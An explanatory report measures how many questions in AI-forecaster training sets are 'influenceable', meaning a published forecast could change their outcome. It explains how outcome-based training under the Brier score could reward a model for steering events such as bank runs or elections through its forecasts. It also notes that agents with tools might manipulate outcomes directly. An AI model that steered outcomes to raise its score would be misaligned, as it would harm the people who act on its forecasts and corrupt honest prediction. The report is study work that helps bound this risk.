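# Measuring the share of influenceable questions in datasets used to train AI forecasters

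## What is an influenceable forecasting question, and why count them?

An influenceable forecasting question asks about a future event whose probability depends on the forecast published about it. A plausible example is whether a bank will suffer a run by Friday, since depositors who read a high forecast may withdraw their money. A question about whether it will rain tomorrow is insulated, meaning that the published forecast has practically no effect on the probability of rain.

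The distinction matters because developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding accuracy on thousands of questions about real events. A model can raise its expected score on an insulated question only by estimating the probability better, but on an influenceable one it could also steer. Steering means choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome, in order to score better. The influenceable share of a question set is the fraction of its questions that are influenceable, under a stated weighting.

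### How a model learns from outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and put news headlines from before that date into the prompt. The model reasoned about the question and gave a single probability. The training program then looked up what had happened and computed a reward.

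The reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower Brier scores are better, so negating the score gives better forecasts a higher reward.

The last step is to update the model's parameters. One method that Turtel and colleagues tried, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers, called rollouts, to the same question. They used four. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average and adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The model went through the questions once, in chronological order, because a second pass would have let it memorize the outcomes.

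Such training improves forecasts. The best version, trained with 100,000 additional machine-written questions and a different update method, scored 0.190 on 1,265 held-out questions (lower is better). OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

A single outcome is little evidence of how good a forecast was. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, since about 30% of events given that probability should not happen. Developers therefore need many questions, and they take them from whatever sources are available.

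Turtel and colleagues used replay training, in which the questions had already resolved and the developers hid later information from the model. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also used replay training, with a model that ran its own web searches on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used live training. Every evening at 20:00, its system collects questions that should resolve the next day and stores the model's forecasts. At 20:30 the following evening, it fetches the outcomes, assigns the rewards and updates the model. The difference between replay and live training matters for steering because a forecast can't change an outcome that has already happened.

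### The response function

A question's response function, f(p), is the probability that the event happens if the forecast p is published. The response slope is how much f(p) changes per unit change in p. If raising the forecast from 0.30 to 0.40 raises the event's probability from 0.30 to 0.32, the slope over that range is 0.2. An insulated question has a slope of zero everywhere.

Weather is the standard example of something forecasts don't influence. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, describe weather forecasts as ones where human responses do not measurably affect the system. People who carry umbrellas because of a forecast don't change whether it rains. One sample question in *FutureWorld* is of this kind. It asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will be between 84 and 85°F.

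A bank run has a rising response, since a higher forecast makes a run more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. On the paper's invented curve for f, publishing 0.3 gives a run a probability of about 25%, and publishing 0.8 gives it about 82%. Three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are self-consistent, meaning that the event's probability equals the forecast once it is published, so a forecaster who published any of them would be right. Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's forecast about the pace of progress in computer chips, is a slower example. Firms treated it as a schedule to keep up with, and Moore remarked that it had become "more or less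 a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

When an epidemic forecast prompts people to take precautions, a higher forecast can lead to a lower peak. Record and Pershing simulated this with a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to removed, and they made the contact rate drop as the forecast peak rose. The peak was about 12% lower than with no response, and exaggerating the forecast lowered it further. When people reacted slowly, the forecast made almost no difference. Because Record and Pershing built the response into the model, the 12% illustrates how a forecast can lower the peak but isn't an estimate for a real epidemic.

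When a higher forecast makes an outcome less likely, there may be no self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still correct after people respond to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylized example in which policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then always leads to few infections, and any other forecast always leads to many.

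The slope can change sign as the forecast changes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers an election in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. In its formula, a candidate's 90% chance of winning stays the same if the published forecast is 0.5 but falls to about 64% if the published forecast is 0.9. This question is influenceable even though a forecast of 0.5 would not affect the outcome.

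### When a scoring rule rewards honesty

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. Under that condition, a forecaster that cares only about its score still has a reason to be honest. Suppose it believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25, which is worse.

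The calculation holds the event's probability at 70% while the report varies. Most work on scoring rules leaves this assumption unstated, though Boeken and colleagues note that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. The assumption is harmless when the response function is flat, but otherwise it is false, because changing the report changes the event's probability.

The bank shows what goes wrong. A forecast of 0.6 is self-consistent and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 0.9 is equally self-consistent and has an expected score of 0.09. The better score goes to the forecast that makes a run nearly certain, even though neither forecast contains a falsehood. (A forecast of 0.1 scores just as well as 0.9, which is some comfort to the depositors.)

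Chan gave an early, clear statement of the general problem. He examined two response functions, one in which the event's probability drifts towards the forecast and one in which extreme forecasts push it back towards 50%. Under both, and for every strictly proper scoring rule, reporting the event's original probability maximizes the expected score only if that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues then considered response functions more generally. They showed that for any strictly proper rule, there is a response function with exactly one self-consistent forecast and a different forecast that scores better. For smooth response functions drawn at random under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme. Research on decision markets had found a related failure in 2010, for the special case where a decision maker acts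 on the forecasts.

The two papers define honesty slightly differently. For Chan, an honest forecast gives the probability before anyone publishes anything, while Oesterheld and colleagues ask for a forecast that is accurate after publication. The second standard is more useful because people read a forecast after it has been published. In Chan's election, a forecaster who published the original 90% would be wrong by 26 percentage points.

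A better scoring rule could partly fix this. For yes/no questions with a bounded slope, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to self-consistent as one likes. But under these rules the stakes vary enormously across the probability range, so a model might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. The training runs described above use the ordinary Brier score, which lacks this protection, so for them the general guarantee of honesty covers only insulated questions.

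This shows where the reward would favour steering, but not that a trained model would discover it. Models can also be told explicitly to score well. An evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes a Brier-type formula and tells the model, in capital letters, to maximize its score.

### What does not count as influence

A forecasting question is influenceable only if a published forecast can affect its outcome. For example, one question in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press event with Emmanuel Macron. If a well-known forecaster had published 90%, and Trump had seen the number and said the word more often because of it, the forecast would have influenced the outcome. It would not count if a trader had bought enough "yes" contracts to raise the market price, because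 that would not have affected what was said at the event. Nor would it count if a reporter with money on the result had asked five questions about Ukraine, because the reporter's questions, rather than a published forecast, would have changed the outcome.

The trader is the easiest to misclassify, because a market price is itself a kind of forecast. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, reports that small orders could move Polymarket's 2024 presidential election price a long way early in the campaign, when trading was thin. Such a move influences the election only if voters, donors or journalists see the new price and change what they do in a way that affects the result. In questions about asset prices, the price is the outcome. If people buy a share because they read a forecast that it will rise, the forecast has influenced the outcome, whereas a forecaster that buys the share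 is acting through a trade rather than through its forecast.

Forecasters can also influence outcomes through actions other than the prediction itself. Oesterheld and colleagues cite earlier work on agents who manipulate the world after making a prediction, and distinguish this from influence through the prediction. Tampering with the official answer belongs in the same category as these other actions. On some decentralized markets, token holders vote on disputed outcomes, and Nechepurenko warns that a concentrated group of voters could decide how a question resolves without affecting the event.

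These are left out because they depend on what the agent can do. A model that can only output a number can influence an outcome only through its forecast. With a bank account and an email address, the same model could influence the outcomes of many insulated questions, even though their response functions would be unchanged. The influenceable share would not include this kind of influence, so it does not measure everything an agent might do to win.

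### Influence depends on publication

Whether a question is influenceable depends on how forecasts on it are published. If the newspaper's AI gives 0.9 and the editor keeps the number secret, the forecast cannot start a bank run, so f is flat and the question is insulated. If the editor prints the same number on the front page, the question may be steeply influenceable. Anyone who labels a dataset therefore has to say how they assume the forecasts will be published.

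Nechepurenko's work on prediction markets offers conditions for filling in that assumption. He argues that a public probability has most influence when:

- it is public and easy to read,
- the move in it persists,
- outsiders treat it as credible, and
- the people concerned are coordinating under uncertainty.

The influence is weaker when the number reverses quickly, when other signals such as polls dominate, or when the audience does not see the source as an authority. He illustrates why persistence matters with two jumps in Polymarket's price for a Trump victory in 2024. After the June debate, the price rose by 11 cents on the dollar, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it started. After the assassination attempt in July, it rose almost as much and stayed there. He predicts a much stronger effect on behaviour from the second jump.

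That remains a prediction, and the index behind it rests partly on qualitative estimates. Nechepurenko acknowledges that the size of the effect on outcomes is an open empirical question. He also cites earlier work which found that public forecasts have mixed effects on behaviour and that these effects are often overstated. His strongest example comes from finance, where traders use market-implied odds of an interest-rate cut to set prices and hedge. In politics, he thinks the response comes mainly from donors, party figures and the media, and much less from voters directly.

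Most of these conditions concern how the forecast is published. A labeller can fix them once for a whole dataset, for instance by assuming that a widely trusted forecaster posts each number prominently and leaves it up. The labeller then has to judge, for each question, whether anyone who could affect the outcome would act differently if the number were different. The clearest way this happens is through coordination, as in bank runs and collapsing campaigns, but requiring coordination is probably too strict. Households that stay in after reading a grim epidemic forecast may be protecting only themselves, but they still lower the epidemic's peak.

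### What the count is for

The share of influenceable questions can reveal differences between training sets that their size does not. Two sets of equal size can pose very different problems if one consists mostly of questions about temperatures and the other mostly of questions about elections and central bank decisions. The share also depends on how questions are sampled. Han and colleagues generate about 2,000 questions a day and keep 500, resampled so that the subject areas are more evenly balanced. This resampling can change the influenceable share even though the questions themselves are not edited.

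The other use of the count is to help bound how much training could reward steering. On an insulated question, moving away from an honest forecast can only worsen the expected score, so any reward for steering has to come from the influenceable questions. A smaller share of these leaves less room for that reward, but how much less also depends on the slopes and on whether anyone publishes the forecasts. The bound applies only to reward during training, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the possibility that a model trained entirely on historical data could still begin to steer by generalization once it is deployed with information that its forecasts can influence the outcome.

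## Which questions have AI forecasters been trained on?

Developers have taken training questions mainly from prediction markets and news archives. People wrote the market questions, and traded on them, before anyone knew the outcome. Language models wrote the news questions, usually after the event. Developers then filtered the questions, mostly to get clear outcomes and a useful level of difficulty. None of the papers described here counts how many of its questions a published forecast could influence, so readers have to infer a filter's effect on the influenceable share from the questions it keeps.

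Some developers train forecasters without using outcomes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 35-billion-parameter model according to another language model's grades for its research and reasoning. That reward doesn't depend on what happened, so changing an outcome wouldn't increase it, whichever questions the model is trained on. The question sets below all come from training that does use outcomes.

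### Questions from prediction markets

The earliest of these sets had almost no filters. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) used 12,100 yes/no questions from Polymarket, excluding only those with ambiguous outcomes. The 9,800 used for training resolved between July and mid-December 2024. The paper's example questions, which come from the test set, differ in how easily a forecast could influence them. One asks whether the tennis player Sebastian Korda will reach the quarter-finals of the Australian Open, and a forecast is unlikely to change how he plays. Another asks whether the investment firm Pershing Square will go public in 2024. A share offering depends partly on whether investors expect it to go ahead, so a prominent forecast could plausibly affect the outcome.

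Turtel and colleagues seem to have applied similarly few filters to the 10,000 Polymarket questions they used later in 2025. They excluded markets in which nobody traded only from the test set, where they needed market prices for comparison. The training set may therefore include questions that attracted no interest.

Afifi and colleagues were choosier. Each of their 2,113 training questions, also from Polymarket, had to meet three conditions:

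- the market's trading volume was at least $5,000,
- its price on the forecast date was between 0.10 and 0.90, and
- the forecast date was 7 to 90 days before the question resolved.

The strictest filters belong to *Forecast-Dojo*, an archive of resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles in which a model forecasts the same event several times as the date advances. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, started their training set with 13,671 events whose markets opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026. They then narrowed it in four steps:

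1. They required a lifetime of at least eight days, which left 9,051 events.
2. They required steady trading. A yes/no market needed at least six trades and 200 shares a day on at least 80% of its days, with no quiet spell longer than three days. Events with several possible outcomes had looser thresholds. This left 1,965 events.
3. They removed events on which the market had been nearly certain of the eventual outcome, or whose price had hardly moved. This left 1,777.
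4. They asked a language model whether the news archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast, and whether any of it gave away the answer. This left 1,338.

The trading rule accounted for most of the reduction, removing 78% of the events that reached it. The final set is about a tenth of the original pool.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on 1,028 events from this archive. They used forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026 so that every event came after the release of the model they started from. The model forecasts each event on several dates, which gives 3,965 event-date tasks, each with its own reward.

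No training set described here lists Kalshi, a US prediction market, as a source. The closest candidate is Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for training a model on the company's own service. It takes its questions from Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark, and describes them as prediction-market questions but doesn't name the exchange. The download covers 869 events, which expand to 5,232 yes/no questions. After a split by date, 3,587 are available for training, and the default settings use 1,024 of them.

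There are more questions than events because one event can include many markets. A football match between PSG and Real Madrid gives three questions, one for each team winning and one for a tie, and some events give more than a hundred. If a published forecast can influence an event, it can probably influence most of the questions about it, so a few large events could greatly change the share of influenceable questions.

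### What the market filters favour

Filters based on trading activity favour questions that people are watching. *Forecast-Dojo* says its trading rule favours "questions with sustained market attention over obscure or inactive events". Its news rule probably has a similar effect, since newspapers write most about events that interest the public. An audience is part of what makes a forecast influential, and Nechepurenko's conditions for influence include a public number that outsiders find credible.

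A question is influenceable only if its audience can affect the outcome. Traders can't affect the result of a tennis final, however heavily they trade on it. Filtering questions by trading activity should therefore raise the proportion with an audience, but it won't necessarily raise the influenceable share. That depends on how much of the popular material is sport and how much is politics or finance, and on how strict the filter is. A minimum total volume of $5,000 is fairly easy to meet, while a requirement of trading almost every day for weeks is much stricter.

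Rules that set a minimum lifetime for questions probably raise the share that are influenceable, because people have little time to read a forecast and respond when a market opens and closes within hours. The question about how often Trump would say "Ukraine" at that day's press event would almost certainly fail an eight-day minimum. A forecast can still affect the outcome of some short-lived questions, since depositors can empty a bank in a day or two.

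*Forecast-Dojo* also excludes events whose markets don't fit entirely inside a nine-month window. This rules out a market on a 2026 election that opened in early 2025, however many people watched it. The rule may remove some of the most influenceable questions, because long-running election markets are among the most likely to publish probabilities that affect donors and party figures.

The price filters remove many questions with prices near 0 or 1 that are close to settled and that no forecast would change, which raises the influenceable share. But they can also remove influenceable questions whose prices are extreme only because the event is rare. For example, a sound bank might have a 2% chance of a run this month. A question about the run would fail Afifi and colleagues' test, even though a trusted forecaster might start the run by publishing a forecast of 80%. The current price doesn't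 distinguish these cases, because influence depends on what would happen under other forecasts.

The influenceable share of *ALPHABET*'s 3,965 tasks could be higher than that of its 1,028 events because of how *Forecast-Dojo* chooses forecast dates. It gives each event roughly as many dates as the square root of its number of eligible days, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. An event with 9 eligible days gets three dates and one with 100 gets ten, so the longer event has more than three times the weight if every date counts equally in training. *Forecast-Dojo* also gives priority to days with sharp price moves or heavy press coverage, when more people were probably paying attention.

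### Questions that language models write from the news

Markets supply only as many questions as people care to write. News archives are much larger, and a language model can turn each article into several questions at little cost. The largest public set made this way is OpenForesight, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. Its developers started with 248,321 English-language articles from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times, dated June 2023 to April 2025. They proceeded as follows:

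1. A language model wrote three questions for each article, taking the answers word for word from the text. This gave 744,963 questions.
2. A second model rejected questions that the article did not clearly answer or that did not look forward in time. This left 295,274.
3. When several questions from one article survived, the second model kept the best, favouring clear answers and high relevance. This left 157,260.
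4. The same model rewrote questions that gave away their own answers, and a text search removed those that still did. This left 150,500.
5. The developers removed questions with numeric answers, which left 62,279.
6. They kept only questions that resolved after 1 January 2024, which left 52,183.

The fifth step, which rejected questions with numeric answers, matters most for the influenceable share because it removed 59% of the questions left after the first four. Numeric answers can include share prices, inflation rates, temperatures and football scores. A forecast can move a share price but not the temperature, so without a sample of the 88,221 rejected questions, it is hard to say whether the step raised or lowered the influenceable share. The remaining answers are mostly names and places, so the set can still include questions about elections and appointments.

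These questions also need a slightly different idea of a forecast. The response function f(p) covers a yes/no question with a single published probability, but in OpenForesight the model has to name an answer and give a probability that the answer is right. A sample question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Publishing "Yulia Svyrydenko, 80%" might affect her chances, and so might publishing a rival's name. A labeller has to consider both, because a model could steer the outcome through its choice of name as well as its probability.

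Training on OpenForesight alone did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people post probability forecasts, so the developers added 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions from 2024 to the final training run. These make up less than 4% of the combined set and can barely change its overall share of influenceable questions, but they are the only ones that people wrote before the outcomes were known.

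In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated yes/no questions about events expected after a chosen date, using only news archived up to that date. A separate language model then checked later news to determine what had happened, and the researchers discarded any question that it could not resolve confidently. This left 5,120 training questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and 500 more for testing.

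The paper describes its outcomes as "independent of the model" and gives an election result and a court decision as examples. This is correct for the training it reports, because the events were over before the model made any forecast. The claim would be much harder to defend for a model whose forecasts people read. A published probability will probably not affect a court's decision, but it may affect an election, as Chan's example of overconfident supporters illustrates. The paper describes feedback loops during deployment as under exploration and does not evaluate them.

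*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to produce a larger set of 7,076 training questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with forecasts 7 to 90 days ahead. The ways a forecast could influence the outcome vary widely within the set. One question is whether the Trump administration will suspend or end its 50% tariffs on imports from India by March 2026. A few officials decide that, and they may well read forecasts about it. Another is whether US consumer prices will have risen by at least 4% over the year. A forecast could affect that only by changing the behaviour of a great many businesses and households within weeks, which seems unlikely.

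Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, also trained on generated questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post written with Mantic in March 2026, describes about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. A language-model pipeline generated them, and the post cites *Future-as-Label* as similar work. Every question takes the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", so the answer depends on when the event happens. People can sometimes hurry or delay an event they could not prevent, so a deadline may make a question more influenceable than one about whether the event ever happens.

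Generated questions can also outnumber market questions in a mixed set. Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 generated questions to their 10,000 Polymarket questions, using a framework from Lightning Rod Labs, the company where several of them work. (The paper's conclusion gives the number of generated questions as 90,000.) On either count, about nine in ten training questions were generated.

### The lean towards events that happened

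Newspapers report events such as factory fires, but rarely report that an event did not happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) argues that questions written from news inherit this bias. Its example is a company that closes early in 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what the company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But journalists stop writing about the company once it has closed, so a question generator working from 2025 news is unlikely to produce that question.

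The omissions that matter for measuring influence are events that forecasts helped to prevent. If a forecast of a severe epidemic persuades people to stay at home and the epidemic turns out to be mild, a question generator working from later articles has less material about a severe outbreak. A bank run that a forecast helped to start, however, would get plenty of coverage. Question sets generated from news are therefore likely to contain too few questions on which a higher forecast makes the event less likely, relative to those on which it makes the event more likely. This could make the measured share of influenceable questions too high or too low.

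OpenForesight leans toward events that happened, because every correct answer comes from an article about one. Datasets that start from earlier news avoid much of this lean. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 27% of the training questions resolved to yes. Thinking Machines reports that 18.8% of similar questions resolved to yes in a Metaculus tournament in early 2025. The gap between these figures does not measure the lean, because question writers can lower the share of yes answers by asking about less likely events.

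Even these sets may be slightly biased towards questions whose outcomes are reported, because someone has to establish each outcome from later news. An election result is easy to find, but if a rumoured merger quietly fails, the news may not report it, and the rule against uncertain resolutions could then remove the question.

Market questions have a smaller version of the problem, which arises when developers keep only questions that have resolved. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve early only if the war happens. If it doesn't, the question stays open and is left out of the dataset. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had resolved early, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial to answer for a forecaster who knew they had already resolved. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this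 in their 2025 test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, but they describe no such rule for the training set.

One of the filters in *Forecast-Dojo* introduces a bias. Roughly speaking, it removes events whose actual outcome had an average market probability above 95%. If two banks each have a 3% market probability of a run and only the second has one, the filter removes the question about the first bank, because the actual outcome had a 97% probability, but does not remove the question about the second. The filter therefore keeps rare events that happened and drops similar ones that did not. This step removed only 188 events, so its effect on the whole set is probably modest, but it affects the sort of question where a forecast might have mattered.

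### Forecasts that nobody could have published

A Polymarket question had a public price while its outcome was still open. If that price influenced the event, the recorded outcome already reflects that influence. For most news-generated questions, nobody could have published a forecast on the exact wording before the event, because the questions were written afterward.

Such a question can still be influenceable, because the definition concerns what would happen if someone published a forecast. The labeller has to imagine a forecaster publishing a number on the date of the model's forecast. This is easy when people were already discussing the event. One example question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* is whether André Ventura will win the Portuguese presidential run-off in February 2026. A forecaster could have published an answer to nearly the same question in January,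 and voters could have read it. The label should therefore depend on the event and not on whether anyone used the question's exact words.

Some questions contain details that only hindsight could supply. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of questions that other researchers had generated from daily news. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimated that over 90% of the questions in the set were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, although they call this judgement subjective.

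If a trusted forecaster had published a probability of 90% on the Detroit question, the police would probably have looked in the trash cans, even though the question looks insulated because it concerns an obscure event with no audience. The question reveals so much that seriously asking it would itself be news. A labeller could therefore call it steeply influenceable, but a dataset full of such questions would then have a high share of influenceable questions that is a poor guide to the forecasts people actually publish. It seems better to count these questions separately, as ones that no forecaster would have asked.

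OpenForesight's filters don't address this directly. Its second model checks that a question is forward-looking, for instance that it uses the future tense, but an oddly specific question can pass that check. *Future-as-Label* is better protected because its generator is given only news from before the forecast date. A person could therefore have asked its questions at the time, provided that the generating model had not been trained on text about later events.

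### Which sets an outsider can audit

To label which questions in a training set are influenceable, an auditor needs the questions, the forecast dates and the rules for deciding outcomes. Knowing how often each question appeared in training also helps. The table below compares the sets on size, dates, selection and access. Sizes are for training questions unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Size and origin | Dates | Selection | Access |
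|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* | 9,800 from Polymarket | Resolved July to mid-December 2024 | Clear outcome | No release stated |
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | 10,000 from Polymarket, plus 100,000 generated | Not stated | No training filters described for the market questions | Proprietary generator; no release of training questions stated |
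| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | After the base model's release | Volume, price and time to resolution | Public |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | 1,338 Polymarket events | June 2025 to February 2026 | Lifetime, daily trading, uncertainty and news coverage | Public |
| *ALPHABET* | 1,028 events from *Forecast-Dojo*, giving 3,965 tasks | August 2025 to February 2026 | As for *Forecast-Dojo*, with later forecast dates | Public |
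| *Forecasting with RL* | 1,024 market questions from Prophet Arena | Closed before 20 October 2025 | Earliest version of each question | Public, under an MIT licence |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* | 52,183 generated from news, plus 2,000 from Metaculus | Articles from June 2023 to April 2025 | Clear, non-numeric answer; one question per article | OpenForesight is public |
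| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 generated from news | Forecasts from July 2024 to January 2025 | Confident resolution | Public |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 7,076 generated from news | July 2024 to January 2026 | Clear outcome, 7 to 90 days ahead | Proprietary generator; examples in the paper |
| *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* | About 10,000 generated | August 2024 to December 2025 | Events with a deadline | Only the Metaculus test questions are public |

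The public sets are enough for a useful first audit. They include market questions, both lightly and heavily filtered, and news questions from both kinds of generator. The live questions in *FutureWorld* would need different treatment because that set changes every day.

An audit of the public datasets can't determine the share of influenceable questions in the proprietary ones. For example, an auditor studying the mixture of 10,000 market questions and 100,000 generated ones might collect similar questions from Polymarket and find that 30% are influenceable. The share for the whole mixture would then be about 3% if none of the generated questions were influenceable, and about 94% if all of them were. The true share is surely well inside that range, but narrowing the range requires at least a random sample of the generated questions.

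An outsider could also measure how the filters in *Forecast-Dojo* affect the share of influenceable questions, because the paper gives the exact thresholds and Polymarket's old questions are available through its public data service. They could label a few hundred of the 7,086 events that failed the trading rule and the same number of those that passed, then compare the shares in the two groups.

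## What do published category counts reveal about the share?

Published category counts group forecasting questions by subject, such as politics, economics or sport. They give a rough idea of where influenceable questions might be but barely narrow down their share, because the outcomes of two questions on the same subject can respond to a forecast in completely different ways. None of the counts described here records whether a forecast could affect the outcome.

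Most of them also describe benchmarks, which developers use to test forecasters rather than to train them. The exception is a set of 11,355 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) used 7,824 of these to train a calibrator, a small language model that corrects another model's forecasts.

### A training set that is mostly politics

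Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator by supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The training penalized it for giving a low probability to the actual outcome and for departing from the spread of human forecasts on the same question. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the questions by subject.

| Category | Metaculus | Polymarket | Total | Percentage of total |
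|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and governance | 1,693 | 4,470 | 6,163 | 54.3% |
| Economics and business | 899 | 1,061 | 1,960 | 17.3% |
| Arts and recreation | 116 | 762 | 878 | 7.7% |
| Security and defence | 391 | 238 | 629 | 5.5% |
| Science and technology | 304 | 185 | 489 | 4.3% |
| Sports | 213 | 226 | 439 | 3.9% |
| Healthcare and biology | 296 | 44 | 340 | 3.0% |
| Environment and energy | 194 | 39 | 233 | 2.1% |
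| Other | 75 | 91 | 166 | 1.5% |
| Education and research | 48 | 10 | 58 | 0.5% |
| Total | 4,229 | 7,126 | 11,355 | 100% |

The total includes 3,531 questions for validation and testing, so the training questions may have a somewhat different mix. Based on the counts alone, politics could make up anywhere from 34% to 79% of the training questions. A figure near 54% is much more likely, although Polymarket questions needed only five recorded prices to be used for training, compared with 100 for testing. The higher requirement favours popular markets.

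Politics and economics account for more than 70% of the set, partly because Dai and colleagues removed questions with little trading and tried to exclude sport, weather and cryptocurrency, which they considered hard to model. Excluding sport and weather probably raised the influenceable share, since forecasts rarely affect match results or temperatures, but excluding cryptocurrency may have lowered it, because traders can move a coin's price after reading a forecast.

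They also dropped Metaculus questions about what the site's users will collectively predict on another question. Forecasters can read a prominent forecast and revise their own, so these outcomes would be some of the easiest to influence.

The categories are approximate. GPT-4o-mini put 226 Polymarket questions under sports even after sport was excluded from the data. Either the exclusion missed them or the model applied the category more broadly than Polymarket does.

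### How the platforms differ

An earlier count shows how much the subjects of questions vary between platforms. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws on a bank that held 6,402 questions after low-quality ones were removed. About a third came from forecasting platforms, and the rest from templates that turn public datasets into questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on each subject for the three largest platforms and for the whole bank.

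| Category | Manifold | Metaculus | Polymarket | Whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and recreation | 11.3% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Economics and business | 3.5% | 7.6% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Environment and energy | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Healthcare and biology | 2.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| Politics and governance | 4.3% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Science and technology | 17.7% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
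| Security and defence | 2.4% | 15.1% | 1.3% | 52.4% |
| Sports | 17.5% | 2.5% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| Other | 40.6% | 16.9% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Number of questions | 372 | 722 | 914 | 6,402 |

Science and technology was the largest category on Metaculus, and sport made up half of the Polymarket questions. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket also has a disproportionate number of questions about cryptocurrency prices. Manifold, where users can bet on almost anything, has many questions about users' own lives, such as "Will I go to the gym today?" These questions may explain part of its large "other" category.

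Personal questions can be extremely influenceable. Someone deciding whether to go to the gym may see that a market gives only a 20% chance that they will, and go because of it. Some questions are about their own forecasts. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) collected about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and similar sites. One asked whether the "yes" price on its own market would close above 50%.

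Karkar and Chopra treated such questions as noise. They removed markets with little trading, then used a language model twice to reject personal, local and otherwise unsuitable questions, which left 392 questions. They used these only for evaluation, but requiring a minimum trading volume for training questions would probably remove many of the same ones. Their final test had 25 questions in each of six categories by design, so the even mix isn't evidence of what people ask on the platforms.

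The mix of categories from the same platform can differ considerably between datasets. Polymarket questions are 51% sport and 21% politics in Karger and colleagues' question bank, but 3% sport and 63% politics in Dai and colleagues' set, which was meant to exclude sport. Among Metaculus questions, science and technology falls from 24% to 7%, while politics rises from 18% to 40%. A likely reason is that Karger and colleagues kept questions that were still open, while Dai and colleagues needed questions with known outcomes. Questions about distant technologies can stay open for years, so a training set of resolved questions will contain fewer of them.

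The mix of categories varies even more between samples of Kalshi questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested models on KalshiBench, a random sample of 300 Kalshi questions that resolved after 1 October 2025. Sport was the largest category, at 27.7%, and only 2.7% of the questions were financial. Dai and colleagues tested their calibrator on 3,208 Kalshi events, of which 52.5% were financial. They again excluded sport, weather and cryptocurrency, but removing those subjects from Nel's sample would raise its financial percentage only to about 4%.

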